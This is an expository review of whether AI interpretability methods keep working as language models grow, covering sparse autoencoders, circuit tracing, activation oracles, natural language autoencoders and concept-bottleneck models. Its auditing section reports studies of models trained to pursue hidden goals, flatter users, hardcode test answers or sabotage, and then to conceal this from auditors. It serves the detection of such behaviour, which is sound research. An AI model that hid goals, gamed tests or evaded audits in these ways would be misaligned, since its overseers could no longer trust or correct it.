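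The Rosetta neurons also became more selective as the models grew, while other neurons did not. One in Pythia-6.9B responds so specifically to JavaScript that Dravid and colleagues could use it to pick JavaScript functions out of a mixed collection of code almost perfectly. In a family of vision models, an AI judge considered a larger fraction of Rosetta neurons to represent a single visual feature as model size increased, but a smaller fraction of the other neurons.

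This might explain why Zimmermann and colleagues saw no improvement. If interpretable neurons are a shrinking minority, a random sample will consist mostly of uninterpretable ones, even if the most interpretable neurons become clearer. A larger model would then contain more interpretable neurons but also far more uninterpretable ones.

The leading explanation for unclear neurons is superposition. A network represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns the activations a into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

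f = ReLU(E·a + e)

â = D·f + d

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ·(f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n))

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of the dictionary D is the pattern of activations that goes with one feature. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features at once. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activations in a dense code that is no easier to understand, and with only the penalty, it could set every feature to zero. Training with both pushes it to describe each activation with a few reusable features, which often correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular city or a kind of programming error.

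*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a low loss doesn't guarantee this. If two features always occur together, for example, the autoencoder can reach a low reconstruction error without separating them.

Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a fixed limit, allowing exactly k features to be active at a time. They trained dictionaries of up to 16 million features on GPT-4 and fitted the error as a function of dictionary size n and the limit k:

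L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26·ln k − 0.017·ln n − 0.042·ln k·ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085·ln k)

Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. With 32 active features, the formula gives:

| Dictionary size | Shrinking part | Constant part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.158 | 0.199 | 0.357 |
| 16 million | 0.101 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.250 |

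A dictionary a thousand times larger would remove only 30% of the error, and four fifths of the remaining error would be the constant term, which does not depend on dictionary size. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 lowers that constant only slightly, from 0.199 to 0.177.

The leftover error affects the model's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder's features can still reveal a great deal, but examining all of them would miss some of what GPT-4 represents.

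Researchers call the unexplained remainder "dark matter" and disagree about what the constant means. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes it as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given number of active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the constant comes from extending a curve beyond the dictionaries anyone has trained, and that another method might do better. This caution seems right, since a good fit over a limited range can't prove that a limit exists. The review also warns that published figures for dark matter measure several different things, so readers can't compare them directly across studies.

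*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) splits the part of one Gemma 9B layer's activations that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained into three. The first part comes from features missing from the dictionary, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is error that a linear formula can predict from the original activations. The third is nonlinear error, which stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. Autoencoders trained on earlier parts of the network reduced this nonlinear error somewhat, which suggests that some of it comes from the method and not from the model.

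Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). The model could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Larger dictionaries found rarer concepts but wasted a larger share of their capacity. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they didn't activate once in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest.

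Gao and colleagues varied the size of the language model as well as the autoencoder, using a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With k fixed, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the autoencoders grew. This is the most direct evidence that a full inventory of features becomes harder to make as models grow. Keeping k fixed is arguably unfair to larger models, though, because they may combine more features at once. The comparison also measured only reconstruction error, so it doesn't show whether individual features become easier or harder for people to understand.

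Later work has added detail without settling this. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula at a single layer, five sixths of the way through the network, and *The Geometric Wall* examines how such laws vary across layers. Anthropic moved on to dictionaries that span all of a model's layers, to trace how features produce an answer.

### Whole computations

A dictionary lists a model's features but doesn't show how they work together. Circuit analysis is an attempt to identify the components that produce a particular behaviour and explain what each contributes.

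The early successes of circuit analysis were on small models, such as a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it picks the right letter once it has identified the right answer. Smaller versions can't do this. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the correct letter 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, though it reached 32% when scored on the text of the answer. The full-sized model chose the correct letter 68% of the time.

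Each of Chinchilla's 80 layers has 64 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one larger block, which processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the answer. Lieberum and colleagues could therefore calculate how much each component directly raised the score of the correct letter. Of the 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution.

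A component's direct contribution to the answer can be a misleading measure of its importance, because later components may cancel it or build on it. Lieberum and colleagues therefore also used activation patching. They ran the model on two questions with different correct letters, copied a component's activation from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer shifted. One attention head mattered much more than its direct contribution suggested, because it passed information to the heads that choose the letter. The two components with the largest direct contributions mattered less than expected, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this.

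Lieberum and colleagues then tried to work out what the letter-choosing heads compute. These heads seem to find something like "the third item in the list" and copy its label. This account worked well on normal questions, where they could compress the information the heads use to three dimensions without hurting performance. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the account only partly explained the heads' behaviour. The methods for locating a circuit still worked on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2, but understanding the circuit remained difficult, even for a task as simple as naming a letter.

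Anthropic automated more of the process in 2025 with circuit tracing. Its researchers trained a model, similar to a sparse autoencoder, that predicts the output of each layer's processing blocks from a few active features. They could then graph which features influenced which others for a given prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas, which promoted the answer Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for those of another state, the answer changed to that state's capital, so in this case the model was using the state as an intermediate step.

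*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The researchers chose those prompts themselves, so the share could be different for ordinary use. Even the successful graphs explain only part of the mechanism, because whatever the features fail to capture enters the graph as unexplained error.

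Anthropic estimated that circuit tracing takes a few hours of human work per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work and yield about 250 satisfying explanations. AI models can do some of this work, as they already write explanations of individual neurons. But in 2025, researchers could use circuit tracing to study selected examples, not to check a model's everyday work.

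Comparing GPT-2, Chinchilla and Claude doesn't show how size affects interpretability, because the models, tasks and methods all changed together, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how large Claude 3.5 Haiku is. In a controlled comparison, researchers would trace the same behaviour in models that differ only in size, and record what share of the prompts they could explain and how long it took. Even the smallest model would have to be capable of the behaviour, which rules out the task that Lieberum and colleagues chose.

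Choosing the tool is harder. Given what Gao and colleagues found, a dictionary of fixed size would put larger models at a disadvantage, but enlarging it for each model means comparing different tools. Researchers would have to run the experiment with both fixed and enlarged dictionaries.

Such a series would still cover only single steps. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and it performs a new computation for each one, so a few hours of work on one token explain very little of how the model reached its conclusion.

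## Do interpretability tools improve when stronger models run them?

People can't interpret all of a large model's features and computations by hand, so researchers increasingly use AI models to do it. If this works, interpretability might keep pace with capability on its own, because more capable models would also be better interpreters. The evidence for this is fairly good for describing single activations but much weaker for investigating a whole model, where AI agents often do no better with interpretability tools than without them.

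### Explaining neurons automatically

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of unmarked passages. The explanation's score measured how closely the predicted activations matched the actual ones, with 1 for a perfect match. This scoring can expose explanations that sound sensible but are wrong, because they lead to bad predictions.

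Bills and colleagues varied both the model that wrote the explanations and the model being explained. More capable explainers got higher average scores, though GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. But the method worked poorly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. If a developer uses its newest model to explain itself, the difficulty of explaining a more advanced model could cancel the gain from the better explainer, even though OpenAI expected explanations to improve as models became more intelligent.

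Most of the scores were low, and only a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put the same explanations through a stricter test of whether a neuron activates on all the text that fits its explanation and on nothing else. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons gave little or no evidence that they played the role described.

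Automatic explanation has since become far cheaper. The research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. At the same cost per feature, explaining the 34 million features in the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost roughly $30,000 to $190,000.

It is less clear that the explanations keep getting better. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that could test its hypotheses, steer the model and revise its explanations. The agent only matched the scores of EleutherAI's simpler pipeline, and human experts scored below both. Machines may have overtaken the experts at this task, or the scores may no longer reflect what makes an expert's explanation useful.

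### Having a model describe its own activations

A more direct approach is to put an activation into a model's input and ask the model what it means. A language model converts every token into a list of numbers before the first layer. Researchers can prompt the model for the meaning of a placeholder word, but replace the placeholder's numbers with an activation from the middle of the network. The model then completes the sentence as if the activation were a word.

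Without further training, the answers are fluent but mostly useless. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, give the example of a feature that activates on code for handling events such as mouse clicks. The untrained method described it as "a small hill or mound of earth". When they multiplied the activation by a different number, the method described it as a formal meeting.

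Their remedy is an adapter, a small function that converts an activation h into a form the model can read:

f(h) = W·h + b

W is a square table of weights and b is a list of numbers. To train the adapter, Pepper and colleagues collected activations from prompts such as "Tell me about bananas" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics and subtracted the average activation, which removes what the prompts have in common. They then adjusted W and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until the model completed the sentence with a correct description of the topic. They tested the adapter on topics left out of training.

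An even simpler adapter replaces W with a single number, which leaves only 4,097 adjustable numbers on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With this adapter, the model's descriptions identified 79.4% of topics exactly, up from 1.3%, and the full version reached 93.7%. An adapter this small can't store descriptions of thousands of topics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to describe its activations.

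Pepper and colleagues trained full adapters for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters to see whether the ability grows with model size. A separate program compared each description with all roughly 50,000 topics, and the description counted as a success if the right topic was among the 100 closest. Random guessing would succeed about 0.2% of the time.

Larger models might do better here simply because they know more about the topics and write better descriptions in general. So each model also played a version of the party game Taboo, describing the topic without using its name or any obvious synonym. The model reads the topic in the prompt, so it needs knowledge and descriptive skill but doesn't have to interpret an activation. The same program scored these descriptions, and the scores serve as a rough ceiling for self-interpretation.

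The Taboo score, which measures the models' knowledge, levelled off at an intermediate size. Self-interpretation with an adapter scored lower but kept improving up to 72 billion parameters, narrowing the gap. Better knowledge can't easily explain the gains that continued after the Taboo score stopped rising. Without an adapter, self-interpretation succeeded less than 2% of the time at every size, so scale helped a great deal only when the models had an adapter.

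Few scaling studies of safety tools are this well controlled. The models belong to one family and share the same training topics and scoring, and the baseline measures the most obvious rival explanation. Pepper and colleagues also ran a stricter version using only the 1,559 topics that all four models described well enough in the Taboo task for the right topic to rank first.

Other factors still change with model size. The adapter grows from about 13 million weights at 7 billion parameters to 67 million at 72 billion. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models have adapters of equal size, and their results are mixed. The 32-billion model did better averaged over layers, but at each model's best layer it identified 32.3% of topics exactly, against 39.9% for the 14-billion model. Each model also interprets its own activations. Wu and Wei found that even a simple probe reads concepts more accurately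 from larger models, so part of the gain may come from clearer activations rather than a better interpreter.

A topic is also easy to read. In a harder test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed sentences such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" without writing out any reasoning. The adapter's descriptions mentioned the unstated intermediate step, in this case Plato, for 91% of 500 questions, compared with 56% without an adapter. But a question counted as solved if any one of 6,400 descriptions, taken across layers and tokens, contained the right name. Even on questions where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name, so someone who didn't already know to look for Plato would have had a much harder time identifying him.

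### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a copy of a model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models on about a million examples each. The examples were of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model was following, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required the oracle to produce the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. The oracle trained on all three kinds did best in ten of twelve comparisons.

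Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But on one of the three kinds of secret, a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle.

The oracles often gave wrong answers without expressing uncertainty, because their training had not taught them to express it. Even a correct answer can provide little information about the model's internal computation. An activation carries a lot of information about the text that produced it, so an oracle can partly reconstruct the text and guess the answer from that.

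In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) wrote new training questions to discourage this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text, but perhaps possible to answer from the first part's activations. The new questions and other changes, such as reading five layers instead of one, raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions contributed the largest single gain. The older questions came from OpenAI's o1, so having a stronger model write the questions may have helped, but the new questions were also better designed.

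Bauer and colleagues also found that they could filter out errors simply by asking the oracle the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight of the ten responses agreed. On the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed the filter. Out of 1,000 items, the filter would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard 283 right ones. Because it only removes answers that vary between attempts, it misses mistakes that the oracle makes every time.

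### Fluent and false

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a check into the training itself. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor R tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning rewards V for text that lets R rebuild h accurately. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

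FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

Here m is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 beat those for two Haiku models on four of five tests of whether the text reveals known information. But the three had different training budgets, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating this as a controlled comparison of model sizes.

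The method has produced some correct leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The autoencoder's text kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

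But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a direct test on Qwen2.5-7B. Before reinforcement learning, both V and R train on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be processing at a given point in a text. The experiment compared an autoencoder that started from ordinary summaries with one that started from deliberately false ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the final claims against the source text:

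| Starting summaries | Variance explained | Claims judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders were almost equally good at reconstruction, although nearly everything the second one wrote was false. Even with ordinary summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning while reconstruction improved. Reconstruction probably worked despite the false claims partly because both autoencoders usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last token, still reached 0.67, so the rest of the text could apparently be almost anything.

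The claims from the Opus 4.6 autoencoder were much more truthful than those from the Qwen autoencoders. Its claims were judged plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. Its reconstruction score of 0.61 was lower than both Qwen scores. The Qwen autoencoders had much less training data, so the difference in truthfulness may not come from the stronger model.

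Those figures partly support the worry that a stronger explainer makes errors harder to notice. If an explanation describes computer code as a hill, a reader can immediately reject it. The reader would find it harder to reject the Opus autoencoder's claim that a passage about Korean historical records mentions the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, because that is a real chronicle of the right dynasty, though the passage never names it. A reader who confirmed the theme and then trusted the details would be wrong about those details roughly three times out of four. None of these studies measured whether people overlook more errors when the explainer is stronger, and a more specific explanation at least gives them more to check.

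Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They also tested explanations by editing them, running the edited text through the reconstructor and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", replacing the rabbit with a mouse in the explanation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Such tests matter most for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the claims safety researchers most need. Anyone can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that false claims about internal reasoning are harder to verify.

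### AI agents as auditors

Auditing games provide a clearer test of whether an interpretation is right. Researchers train a flaw into a model, then see whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, used AI agents as auditors. Their investigator agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It uncovered a hidden goal in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. Part of that gain comes from making more attempts, since even four independent runs at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time.

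Two other agents had narrower tasks. One built tests for a behaviour researchers named in advance, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of probing conversations and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person still had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Interpretability tools and data search were key to finding the hidden goal. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only if its training data included the documents that had planted the goal. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as an indirect way to search those documents. In their own version of the game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and no access to the training data, agents found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder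 and less than 3% of the time without one. A sparse autoencoder trained on general data didn't help. The natural language autoencoder also didn't help agents that could search the pretraining text, because a simple search for "reward model" found the responsible documents almost immediately.

All of these results on the hidden goal come from a single game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Each model learned its behaviour from either documents describing it or example conversations, and was then trained in one of two ways not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run.

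With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best addition, at 58.0%, involved no interpretability at all. A helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format, and the investigator read the results. The effect of tools that use the model's internals, averaged over five of them, depended on how the target had learned its behaviour and how well it had learned to hide it:

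| Source of the behaviour | Training not to confess | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

On average, the interpretability tools lowered the agent's success rate on the models that hid their behaviour best, which are arguably the ones that matter most. Individual tools sometimes helped a lot. On one model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs through conversation, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with a tool that only generated prompts.

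A tool can surface the right evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One target model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked generic coding questions. Other tools misled agents. For example, steering a target's activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agents then spent their time investigating.

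Auditing is easier when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that were trained to sabotage Anthropic but not trained to hide it, and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the choice of tool design may matter less as agents become more capable. Their experiment couldn't test this because the investigator was always Claude Haiku 4.5. They have released the 56 models, so others could repeat the experiment with progressively stronger investigators, testing each with and without the interpretability tools. If stronger agents make better use of the tools, the gap between their success rates with and without them should grow. If both rates rise equally, the agents are getting better at investigation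 but not at using the tools.

In a related and discouraging result, Anthropic found that none of three interpretability tools helped models predict how a target model would behave, though all three had helped in earlier auditing games. The predictors worked from a transcript, either alone or with up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three model families, even after attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better.

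## Can interpretability be built into a model, and does it survive scaling?

The tools described so far work on models that weren't trained to be easy to interpret. Developers can instead train a model so that part of its computation is readable from the start. Researchers have tried this with several kinds of language model, and two projects also measured what happens as the models grow. The company Guide Labs made the last step of the computation partly readable with few apparent drawbacks, and its measures of interpretability improved with scale. OpenAI made whole circuits readable, but only in tiny models and with 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of computation.

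### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck is a layer that converts a model's activations into a strength for each of a set of named concepts. The model then predicts from those strengths alone. If the prediction is a weighted sum of the strengths, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed.

Suppose a model has two concepts, tennis and law, and has to continue the sentence "She walked onto the court and picked up her". It computes a strength of 0.9 for tennis and 0.2 for law. Each concept has a fixed weight for every possible next word, and its contribution to a word's score is strength times weight:

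| Next word | Tennis | Law | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| racket | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1 | 3.5 |
| brief | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | −0.3 |

If these are the only two options, "racket" has a probability of about 98%. We can also use the table to predict the effect of an edit. Setting tennis to 0 changes the scores to −0.1 and 0.6, which makes "brief" more likely, at 67%. Probes don't guarantee that such predictions will hold, since they can pick up information that the model doesn't use.

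But the explanation only starts at the concept strengths. How the network arrived at a concept strength of 0.9 for tennis is as hard to explain as anything in an ordinary model.

### Steerling-8B

In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs announced a language model of this kind with about 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues, the company's research team, later published the full method and a study of how it scales.

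The team first built a library of concepts. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages of text. The team grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus with these concepts. To check the concepts' names, the team showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate possible names from 1 to 5, without saying where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This is encouraging, although the test covered only 34 concepts.

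The concept module sits between the network's last layer and its output. It splits the activations h for each token into three parts:

h = k + u + r

Here k is the sum of the named concepts, each a learned direction multiplied by its strength. The second part, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model develops on its own. The remainder r is whatever the other two leave out. Since the output step is linear, the score of any next word y, with output weights W(y), splits exactly as well:

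score(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + r·W(y)

Extra losses train the module to detect the labelled concepts, rebuild the rest of h from unnamed concepts, and keep the two sets from carrying the same information. Training also removes the remainder at random, so that the model learns not to rely on it.

### What happened as the models grew

Madsen and colleagues compared four families of models, two autoregressive and two diffusion. The autoregressive models predict one token after another, as most language models do, while the diffusion models fill in hidden tokens in blocks of 64. One family of each type had the concept module. The team trained every family at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes at each budget, and gave smaller models more text to keep total compute about the same.

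Madsen and colleagues describe the module as adding a small, fixed amount to the loss at every scale. In their fits, ten times more compute lowers the loss by 13% for ordinary autoregressive models and 15% for those with concepts. For diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%. The models with concepts improved slightly faster, probably because the library is the same size in every model and so holds back small models most. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B.

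These results support the claim that the penalty didn't grow over the range tested. They don't establish that it is constant, because the fitted curves, extended far enough, would show the models with concepts overtaking the ordinary ones. The team describes the sweeps as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the listed budgets for models with concepts run from 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 30. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10^22 operations, about 250 times the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, fairly close to the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models. But the team had no ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, so it couldn't measure the penalty directly at that scale.

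They also tracked four measures of interpretability:

- Concept loss is the error in detecting the labelled concepts in new text.
- Independence loss measures how much the named and unnamed parts overlap.
- Concept contribution is the share of a word's score that comes from the concepts, named or unnamed, and not from the remainder.
- Alignment is an AI judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words that a concept promotes most match its name.

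All four improved with compute in both types of model. Along the fitted curves for diffusion models, from the smallest budget to the largest, independence loss falls from about 15 to 7, contribution rises from 0.72 to 0.82, and alignment rises from 2.8 to 3.6. Extending the curves to Steerling-8B gave good predictions for three of the measures:

| Measure | Better if | Predicted | Measured | After instruction training |
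|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Independence loss was better than predicted here, but a second formula, which treats model size and amount of text separately, had predicted 0.62. The second set of fits also showed that concept detection and independence depend mostly on model size, while alignment depends mostly on the amount of text. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* points out that no single way of spending a compute budget is therefore best for all four.

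Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven standard benchmarks, about 10% below the 57.8 average of six open models of similar size. Those models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from building in interpretability. After both sides had instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, the gap was about 26% on a different set of six benchmarks.

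### How much the concepts explain

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* overstates the module's effect by describing it as one that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The remainder is defined as whatever the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original activations. When the finished model runs, its output step receives exactly the numbers it would receive if the module were removed. The module breaks the prediction down without restricting it, which may be a large part of why it reduces performance so little.

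Madsen and colleagues tried to create a real bottleneck in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by deleting the remainder, but they kept the remainder in the end. Without the remainder, accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test on which guessing scores 25%, ended at about 31% instead of 36%.

A concept contribution of 0.876 is also weaker evidence of interpretability than it seems, because the measure includes unnamed concepts and adds up the sizes of the contributions regardless of sign. Suppose the named concepts add 3 to a word's score, the unnamed concepts subtract 3, and the remainder adds 1. The concepts cancel out, so the final score of 1 equals the remainder's contribution, yet the measure attributes 6/7, or 86%, to the concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that people can try to name an unnamed concept by looking at the words it promotes,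 but the design was supposed to replace this kind of after-the-fact interpretation.

The concept loss is hard to judge for a different reason. The labelling model assigned about eight of the 33,732 possible concepts to each passage in a held-out sample. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8.3/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0023. If the training labels are similarly sparse, the published loss of 0.002 is barely better than that.

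The company chose all four measures, and three of them closely follow losses that it trained the models to reduce. Improvement on those three partly shows that larger models learn their training objectives better. The fourth, alignment, is more informative because the company didn't train for it directly in the scaling runs.

About 33,600 of the library's entries describe the content of a text, about 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and only 8 concern alignment. The breakdown of a misleading email about an investment might therefore list finance and a formal tone but nothing that indicates deception.

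A concept's name can also be wrong or incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. A critic in the forum thread *Steerling-8B* argues that training a model on concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the output score by construction, but earlier layers may already have determined the answer for reasons the concepts don't capture.

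Steering partly tests whether a concept's direction matches its name. If it does, adding the direction to the activations should make the model write about that concept. After pretraining, roughly a third of the less common concepts never activated, however strongly the team added them. The model then had a further round of training, including short phases that taught it to respond to steering. This raised its combined score for expressing the concept and writing well from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. The steering phases probably account for only part of that gain. In a shorter trial of this further training, the score was 1.09 without them and 1.19 with them. Before any of this further training, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study of Steerling-8B and an ordinary model, concluded that mechanistic methods couldn't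 correct the models' errors. The study deserves some caution, because it describes the whole library as medical, when only 8% of the concepts belong to medicine.

None of this has been tried near the frontier. Training Steerling-8B took less than a thousandth of the 10^26 operations that California sets as its threshold for a frontier model. The last stage of training used example answers, and no stage used reinforcement learning, the source of many recent capability gains. Instruction training alone nearly doubled the overlap between named and unnamed concepts. Reinforcement learning could also affect the concepts, though it might leave them intact. The company projects that the module would take up under 1% of a frontier model's parameters, but this assumes that the library stays the same size. With sparse autoencoders, larger models needed larger dictionaries.

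### Making the whole network sparse

A concept module leaves everything before the last step unexplained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the earlier steps readable. In an ordinary network, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron can draw on thousands of inputs. The OpenAI team trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated features.

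The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit's components severely damaged performance, so the model did depend on them.

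The quotation-mark circuit uses only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The copied signal determines which closing mark the model outputs.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar capability. Correctly predicting a failure nobody had seen is much stronger evidence of understanding than explaining known behaviour.

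The team explained three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. It chose them because they looked simple. The later *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) suggests that readability extends beyond hand-picked cases. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

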